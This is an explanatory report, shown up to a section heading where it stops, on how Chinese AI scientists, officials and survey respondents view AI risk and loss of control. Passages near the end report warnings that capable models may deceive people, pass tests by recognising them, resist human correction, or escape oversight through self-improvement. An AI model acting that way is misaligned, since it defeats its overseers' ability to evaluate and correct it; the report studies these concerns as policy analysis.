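# What Chinese AI leaders think about AI safety, and whether time is short to align powerful agents

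## Who are China's AI leaders, and how can outsiders learn what they think?

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since about 2020, some of China's best-known computer scientists have publicly warned that such systems could one day escape human control. The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party has used similar language since 2023. Others in China, including company founders and government advisers, see the warnings as premature or as a foreign attempt to hold the country back.

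Who holds which view in China also matters outside the country. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes a common American argument: the United States can slow AI development only if China does, and China won't, so the United States can't. The claim that China won't slow down is about what people in China want, and Thompson reports that many who rely on it first admit they are not experts on China.

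### Terms

Much of the worry concerns agents, AI systems that take many actions by themselves to complete a task, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails in a capable enough agent, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. (Chinese official texts also use that phrase more loosely.) Some researchers argue that developers must align agents before the agents become able to resist correction, because afterwards it will be too late. We call this the window argument.

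Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though speakers differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and it might make the step from AGI to superintelligence short. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Several leading Chinese companies release models this way.

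### The people

Senior academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives often dominate the debate. Sheehan (2024), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and that business leaders there are less eager and less able to shape public debate. The most eminent of these academics is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Zhang Bo, also at Tsinghua, helped set up its AI research group in 1978. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

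Other scientists run state-backed laboratories. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which trained some of China's first large language models. Zhou Bowen, who spent more than a decade at IBM, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gao Wen heads Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and has lectured the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, on AI. Two policy advisers also come up repeatedly. Xue Lan is a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

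The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Their founders speak publicly less often than the professors do, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, is a partial exception because he signed a 2024 statement with Chinese and Western scientists on limits that AI development should not cross.

Xi Jinping and the party-state rank above all of them. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) sorts the state's agencies into two rough camps. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, care most about controlling information and society. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology care most about the speed of adoption. A smaller community, which includes the Ministry of Science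 and Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory, worries about the most advanced systems, but Lee says it has far less authority than either camp. Foreign readers are still likely to hear more from this community than from the other two.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan notes that it can refer to catastrophic AI accidents, a model's cybersecurity, or "content security", which in practice means keeping politically sensitive material offline. Some translators write "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant.

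The translation of *anquan* can change what a policy appears to be about. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. The regulators wanted to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. Translating the term as "safety evaluations" makes China seem to have been checking for dangerous AI before almost anyone else.

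The surrounding text sometimes helps clarify what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears near others on food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere, so Sheehan infers that the Party meant large-scale public dangers. The official explainer then discussed jobs and privacy, which made the meaning unclear again.

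"Human control" is also ambiguous. Lee asks whose control Xi means, given that the Party's immediate concern is its own command over information, data and social order. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, counts regime security as part of the core of what Beijing calls AI safety. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean just "general-purpose AI". According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, official texts could safely be read that way in 2017 but no longer can, because the latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. A translated call for "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence of worry about loss of control unless the surrounding text mentions that danger.

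### From the 2021 norms to the slowdown dispute

In September 2021 a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. Under these norms, AI should always remain under human control and, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, people should keep the right to suspend an AI system at any time. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), notes that the document specifies no means of enforcement or punishments. An analyst told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had previously offered only high-level principles on AI ethics. Still, the norms were nonbinding rules from a single ministry, and they are better evidence of the views of the advisers who drafted them than of the leadership's views.

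ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the argument public. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. BAAI held a full-day forum on the safety of advanced AI in June. In October Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the demand for human control, and in November China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI risks. But Beijing also wanted growth after its Covid lockdowns, and it softened its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023.

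At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Chinese institutions then spent much of 2024 competing to become China's counterpart, and some already claimed that role on their websites. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) emerged from this competition in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

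CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and also advises the government. Several members test AI models, but the association does not. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. Fu Ying has said that CnAISDA has government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provides it. The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English name. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the Party may back it largely to secure a place in international discussions. If so, the association's existence is decent evidence of what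 Yao and Xue think, but rather poor evidence of what Xi thinks.

Most recently, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. In it, he also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

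Evidence in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) suggests that Beijing may have been rejecting the chip controls in Amodei's essay rather than the slowdown. American AI executives and over a thousand employees had made similar appeals for a slowdown in June and July, and no official statement followed. The official replies to Amodei dealt overwhelmingly with how his essay treated China. Sheehan and Zhuang found Chinese engineers and policy people sceptical about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but that scepticism does not amount to refusal.

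There were further mixed signals in the autumn. According to the White House, the two governments agreed during Xi's visit to Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In November the Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). On 2 December Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

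### What counts as evidence

Outsiders can't observe beliefs directly, so they must infer them from six kinds of evidence. The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest, based on how hard it would be to produce the evidence without holding the belief and whether anyone else can check it.

1. Observed conduct comes first, because staff and money are expensive props. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws a telling contrast. Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, yet BAAI produces little safety research. Conduct leaves motives open, however, and outsiders see only part of it. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results, so a silent company may be careless or merely discreet.
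2. Surveys are the only evidence on this list that can show how common a view is. They need a known sample and respondents who trust the promise of anonymity. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes asking about a dozen influential Chinese policy people to rank seven risks, in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Job losses rose from sixth place to second. That is a hint of a changing mood, and Sheehan himself calls the exercise "very unscientific" and warns that the rankings may not reflect deeply held beliefs.
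3. Signed statements tie a named person to exact words. They show what someone is willing to endorse in public, and say little about how strongly the person feels or what he or she would give up. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training the largest models; two years later he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences. Governments have their own reasons to sign. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no new requirements on China and helped it keep its seat at the table.
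4. Speeches cost less than signatures, but a long run of them to home audiences counts for something. Might Chinese warnings about AI be theatre for foreigners? The same essay on Chinese scientists thinks this unlikely, since most of the remarks it cites appeared in Chinese, on local platforms, often before exclusively Chinese audiences. It does suspect that some experts talk about safety to join a global class of visionaries, above all those who came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it.
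5. Anonymous conversations can bring out what nobody will say on a stage. They also depend on whom the researcher happens to know, and readers cannot check them. Repetition helps. Several policy people told Sheehan independently that a 2024 outcry over driverless taxis in the city of Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously, and he is fairly confident of it. Someone also told him that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by booking and cancelling rides. He searched online and found no trace of this.
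6. Leaked remarks come last, at least until something else supports them, because no one vouches for the text. In July 2026 minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online, and analysts mined them for his motives, as in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) said that Bloomberg had not verified the posts. It also said, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising partly because the online reports of his comments frustrated Liang. The South China Morning Post, citing a source of its own, reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors of his commitment to AGI. The gist therefore looks sound. Any single sentence from the minutes does not deserve the same trust.

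### Reading public speech

Most of the record consists of signatures and speeches, and political pressure affects both. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how shrewd people rarely voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and how a prominent figure may repeat an assigned message without agreeing with it. But experts have considerable freedom, within fuzzy limits, to say what they think on issues where the top leadership has not yet decided its position.

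The date of a remark therefore matters almost as much as its content. A scientist who warned of catastrophe in 2021, when the leadership had said next to nothing about such risks, was probably not following instructions. Praise for "human control" after Xi adopted the phrase in 2023 is much less informative. Remarks against slowing down are also less informative when they match the official position. Two days after the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay, the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They may well believe this, but an outsider can't tell from the article.

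Gao Wen's views are harder to interpret. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper predicting that self-improving AGI would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures, but in 2026 he put development first. He may have changed his mind or fallen into line. The two positions may also be consistent, because in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, and someone can fear a distant danger without seeing a reason to slow down now.

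Silence is even harder to interpret. Wang recalls that the authorities suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised state surveillance, and that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. More recently, Beijing barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the firm's sale to Meta. Founders have learned to be careful about what they say, so a chief executive's silence about AI risk is close to no evidence of what they think.

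None of Wang's examples, though, involves someone punished for warning that AI might escape control. That subject seems fairly open. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found four well-known Western essays on advanced AI freely accessible in mainland China, two of which probably had over a million readers each. Those readers may not have been persuaded. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many Chinese people find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. People probably face less pressure for saying that AI is dangerous than for saying that China should slow down or that the Party's own control is part of the danger.

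Commercial interests, as well as politics, influence what people say about AI. Zhang Bo, an early voice on AI risks, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how US technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China, and Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) alleges that the American executives now calling for a slowdown are protecting their market dominance. The Global Times has an obvious motive for saying so, but many Americans suspect the same. Because American executives have commercial reasons to talk about the future of AI and Chinese founders have political reasons to keep quiet, comparing only their public statements would probably exaggerate how much their views differ.

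## What do surveys show about Chinese attitudes to AI risk?

Surveys partly avoid this problem because people can answer them without being publicly named. But few Chinese surveys cover the dangers of advanced AI, and hardly any reached the engineers who build it. Three go into some detail. One covers students at two elite universities, and the other two are open online questionnaires from a Beijing institute that Zeng Yi founded. There are also polls that compare public opinion across countries, and international surveys of AI researchers in which Chinese respondents are a minority.

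### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students, 510 at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, nine questions between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited through Treehole, an online platform that each university restricts to its current students. They paid respondents 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. The WeChat accounts and a check on IP addresses kept out bots, outsiders and repeat entries.

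Among the students, 80% agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society" and 7.5% disagreed, while 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. (The report's opening summary misprints the 85.3% as 31%.) The support for regulation is hard to interpret without knowing how many students would also want the government to regulate other industries, such as video games or food delivery.

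Corvino and Li interpret another answer as support for working with the United States. Of the students, 60.7% disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed. Many of those who disagreed probably thought cooperation was necessary for safety, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe even with cooperation would also disagree.

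Only 17.3% of the students thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.7% rejected the idea. They ranked misaligned AI last among the likely causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

Ranking AI last is less dismissive than it sounds. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave them a nearly identical list in 2023. A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think each danger is. A student who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 5% chance may rank them in the same order as a student who thinks AI is harmless. When Corvino and Li offered a list of only AI risks, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy, which got 26.6%. When lower choices were counted too, misinformation overtook existential risk, which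 fell to third.

Doubt about how capable AI will become probably explains some of the calm. Only half of the students agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than people, and 32.6% disagreed. Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were more doubtful. All the students answered well before today's agents existed.

Corvino and Li conclude that the students are more optimistic about AI, and less worried about existential danger, than people in the United States and Europe. Their comparison points that way on extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American adults, 17% called extinction from AI very likely and another 27% called it somewhat likely. But the difference is reversed for daily life, where 72% of American adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their lives, compared with 49% of the Chinese students.

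A bigger problem is that students at two elite universities are not comparable to US adults as a whole. They are younger and better educated, and many can expect to profit from AI. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析*, a study of what Chinese citizens know and feel about AI, cite earlier research in which highly educated people were more supportive of AI, and older people and workers in traditional industries were more anxious. Asking students at Stanford and MIT the same questions would test more fairly whether nationality explains the difference.

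The sample's gender balance matters much less. About 60% of respondents were men, and 82.9% of the men agreed that AI will do more good than harm, compared with 75.8% of the women. Weighting men and women equally would lower the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

### What the margin of error leaves out

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,028 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure. For the 17.3% who thought that AI could threaten humanity, the margin is 2.3 points.

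These margins only account for random sampling error. Corvino and Li surveyed students who used Treehole, noticed the questionnaire and were willing to answer it for a few yuan, rather than a random sample of all students. If such students like technology more than their classmates do, every sample recruited this way will be biased in the same direction, however large it is.

The margin of error also doesn't account for students who worried about AI but hid it. If one in five of the worried students hid it, the true share would be 21.6% rather than 17.3%. If half did, it would be 34.6%. The calculated margin would still be about two points in both cases. A sample of 100,000 would shrink that margin to a fraction of a point, but it wouldn't reduce the error from students hiding their worry.

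It is unclear how many students held back, if any. Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian system may give the answers they think others want, and the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive the money. The questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most political, and on both the majority agreed with the government. However, one of the two researchers wrote in a comment under the copy of *Survey* on LessWrong, an online forum, that the students had seemed relaxed and mostly amused, because private surveys are so uncommon in China. The researcher called this impression "just vibes". Answers to the extinction question were probably affected least, since warning about AI catastrophe seems fairly safe in China.

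### Zeng Yi's two surveys

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report an earlier survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and collected 1,032 valid responses. The researchers posted the questionnaire online and shared it through WeChat feeds and groups, so anyone who came across it could take part. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations. The questionnaire used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence.

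Among respondents, 77.1% said that people should develop strong AI, and 68.4% said that it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. These people would count as "worried" or "enthusiastic" depending on which answer a headline reported.

These views can be consistent. People could answer yes to the question about risk whether they thought the chance of disaster was 1% or 90%, and about 69% thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. Many respondents also expected large gains in productivity. Still, the result is surprising if you assume that people who see an existential risk will want to stop.

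The survey included 63 experts with honours from BAAI or from one of three Chinese scientific societies, such as the China Computer Federation. Of all the groups in these surveys, they most closely resemble the senior scientists who advise the government. Among them, 72.1% saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the full sample, and 79% wanted strong AI to be developed. Some gave reasons for concern that would be familiar to Western safety researchers, including that people might be unable to constrain such systems and that the systems might compete with humans for resources.

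Zeng and Sun's 72.1% comes from only 63 experts, all of whom had accepted an invitation. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The answers are also old, and only about 5% of the experts expected that by 2030 AI would be able to adapt to its surroundings as well as a human does. But because they answered so early, they were probably not repeating an official line.

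In this survey, 89.1% of respondents chose a date for strong AI from a list that ended with "after 2120", and the most popular choice was 2050. Corvino and Li misreport this as around 90% expecting strong AI only "after 2120". Zeng and Sun's own summary is easy to misread this way. Corvino and Li also use the figure to suggest that Chinese experts expect strong AI later than foreign experts do, but it can't be used to compare the two groups.

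The second survey was about the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, which would have applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the answers of 566 people who had completed an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. Of these, 27.4% supported the proposed pause, and another 5.7% wanted to pause work on all large models. A further 30.6% were against a pause, and 29.5% did not believe one would work.

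Of the same respondents, 90.8% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Even among those who opposed the pause, 82.7% supported the framework.

Among this survey's respondents who worked on large AI models, 45.7% opposed the pause, a higher share than in other fields, but 81.4% supported the mandatory framework. These percentages fit a group of 70 people (32 opposed the pause and 57 supported the framework), or possibly a multiple of 70. With 70 people, the margin of error on the 45.7% figure would be about 12 points, even with perfect random sampling.

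Both questionnaires came from a group known to be concerned about the long-term dangers of AI, and people who share that concern may have been more likely to see them and respond. Any such bias can't have been overwhelming, since 86% of respondents to the 2023 survey expected large AI models to have a positive effect on society.

### How the question changes the answer

Zeng and Sun found that 68% of respondents saw an existential risk, whereas Corvino and Li found that 17% did. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese opinion changed much between 2021 and 2024. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which they defined as equalling or surpassing people in every respect. Corvino and Li asked about machines with AI, and half of their students did not agree that AI would ever be more intelligent than people. The samples also differed, so we can't tell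 how much of the gap comes from the wording.

Support for restraint varies just as widely. The American figures in this table are the ones that Corvino and Li cite for comparison.

| Respondents | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, 2023 (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence) | Pause of at least six months on systems beyond GPT-4 | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| The same people | Either that pause or a six-month pause on all large models | 33.0% | 30.6% |
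| The same people | Mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework | 90.8% | – |
| 1,028 students, 2024 (Corvino and Li) | Worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| The same students | Regulation by the Chinese government | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| American adults, 2023 (YouGov) | Pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| American adults, 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | A similar pause, in slightly different words | 51% | 25% |

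An advocate of slowing down could quote the 91% and an opponent the 27%, although both figures come from the same 566 people. The gap is partly due to wording, but a pause and a framework are also different policies. A pause has an obvious drawback, while "framework" is vague enough that respondents can imagine whichever rules they prefer.

The answer options also affect the results. Respondents to the questionnaire on the pause could answer that a pause would not be effective, and almost 30% did. If the only options had been "yes" and "no", these people would have had to choose one, and measured support could have been anywhere between 33% and 63%. It would also be accurate to say that 60% of respondents either opposed a pause or thought it wouldn't work.

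American polls on regulation show a similar spread. In a November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll, 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. Two months later, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. The more specific question got much less support, though the two polls also used different samples.

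Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings isolates the effect of wording, and the best example comes from outside China. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half estimated how many years it would take for this to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being possible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be possible within a set number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. If a change in format can double experts' forecasts, a ten-point gap between two Chinese polls with different questions deserves little weight.

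### Comparisons of public optimism

In polls, the Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 35% of Americans. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said that the benefits outweighed the risks. The lower Chinese figure in the later poll is not good evidence that optimism declined, since the two firms ran separate surveys.

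Two polls found a gap of more than 30 points, so the difference is probably real. But whether AI's benefits exceed its risks is a different question from whether people could lose control of it. Most respondents were probably thinking about the AI they use. The New York Times describes medical chatbots that spare patients long queues, shopping assistants inside popular apps, and driverless taxis in more than a dozen Chinese cities. Most of the leading Chinese models are free. A professor of the digital economy in Shanghai told the newspaper that people find these services useful and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

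The state also influences what the public hears about AI. Officials promote it as an engine of growth, and censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars. China also has no independent trade unions, which in the West are among the loudest critics of AI. So even in an anonymous survey, Chinese respondents may answer honestly but have heard few of the arguments against AI.

ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, warns against sweeping claims about Chinese enthusiasm. It cites a four-country survey in which only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to the question about AI. Both results are older than ChatGPT, but the first suggests that general Chinese optimism about AI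 doesn't extend to every use of it.

The Chinese state can sample its own population far better than foreign pollsters or questionnaires shared on WeChat can. *我国公民科学素质的发展现状与特征* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a national survey of scientific literacy that the China Association for Science and Technology and the National Bureau of Statistics ran in 2024. It was the fourteenth such survey since 1992, and Tang and colleagues based their study of attitudes to AI on it. If the next round included a few questions about loss of control over AI, outsiders would probably learn more about the Chinese public than they have from all the online questionnaires so far, although people may be less frank in a government survey.

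### Researchers who work on AI

Surveys of AI researchers are more relevant here, but the large ones provide very little information about China. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to every author they could find, offered each $50, and got a response rate of 15%. They grouped the results by the region where respondents took their first degree and did not report on China separately. Their "Asia" figures therefore combine China with India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, and would include someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California.

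Within these limits, researchers with Asian degrees gave a higher median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for those with North American degrees and 5% for those with European degrees. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, however, the Asian group looked no more worried than the North American group. Both gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes, while the Asian group gave 15% to extremely good ones, compared with 10% for the North American group.

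The same survey found that researchers with Asian degrees expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the other respondents did. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 also found shorter forecasts in Asia than in North America. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all three rounds predate the agents of the past two years. None of the rounds separated China from the rest of Asia, though people sometimes cite the results as a sign that Chinese researchers take powerful AI more seriously.

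*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey, though its answers date from June and July 2024. The researchers invited almost 100,000 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control, while 10.6% were about malicious use.

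This is compatible with the finding by Grace and colleagues that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A researcher may put that chance at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities of extinction steers people towards that subject, and that the organisation behind the earlier survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint. But a question that allows only one answer is also biased, since it leaves out people's second and third worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

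The survey could have given a rough estimate of the views of researchers in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't compare worries by country, only by gender, employer and several attitudes. About 300 respondents worked in China, or 8% of those who named their country of work. A sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points at most, before accounting for any bias. The questionnaire was also available only in English, so it probably missed many researchers who mostly read and write in Chinese.

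Other surveys of experts don't fill the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly authors from one leading conference, and compares them by type of job. Its results also show why wording matters. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 international specialists in AI risk, who don't represent ordinary engineers in any country. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that researchers in China and Germany were the most open to AI, but that survey, by the publisher Wiley, was about using AI in research.

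No known survey covers staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or the other leading Chinese developers. The closest substitutes are the 70 or so people working on large models who answered the 2023 questionnaire on the pause, and the roughly 300 AI scholars and developers who answered Zeng and Sun's survey in 2021. Company researchers are hard to survey in any country. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Chinese staff would also have to trust that neither their employer nor the authorities could trace their answers. For now, outsiders have to rely on anonymous conversations to learn what these engineers think.

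## What do leading Chinese scientists say in public about losing control of AI?

Surveys have included few of China's AI engineers, but several of the country's most senior AI scientists have publicly discussed losing control of AI. They disagree about how it would happen, and even more about how to respond.

### How people could lose control

In June 2025 Andrew Yao urged people to take existential risks from AI seriously, and said that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. Both remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose statements that make China look willing to cooperate, so the memo is better evidence of what people said than of how typical their views are.

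Developers check a model mainly by testing it and watching what it does. Deception would undermine this, because a model that recognised the test could pass by giving the expected answers.

A month later Yao gave another reason for concern, from his own field, the theory of computation. Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports him saying that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave, so developers have to rely on samples of its behaviour. Yao also said that AGI was arriving faster than expected. He proposed better governance but didn't say in the interview which rules he had in mind.

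Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned about self-improving AI in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he argued that AI already shows some capacity for self-improvement, and that once it runs its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI may give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

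Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found the speech notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo in April and had not previously spoken in public about such risks. But he gave safety and governance only one slide, and Concordia AI doesn't report him proposing any remedy. It is also unclear from his remarks what he told the Politburo.

Zeng Yi doubts that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence care about people. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

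Zeng explained his reasoning more fully to a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). If a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, he said, its abilities could amplify the difference into a catastrophe. He also expects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), today's main method of teaching values to models, to fail. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind that people rate highly. Zeng expects that people won't understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts, and they can't reliably rate what they don't understand.

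Zeng's ideal is an AI that develops its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition instead of relying only on rules from outside. But an AI with its own moral views might decide that people were mistaken and resist their corrections. Zeng could reply that a superintelligence would get around imposed rules anyway, but that is as much a reason not to build one as a reason to give it morals. Most Chinese safety researchers seem to prefer AI that reliably follows clear rules, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which the American host, Nathan Labenz, describes a two-week visit in July 2026.

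Zeng also said it would be better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk something irreversible. He was talking about humanity in general, and China Daily noted that his views were not necessarily its own. Still, he said this to People's Daily seven months before the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay, which suggests that slowing down was not a forbidden subject in early 2026.

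### Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun

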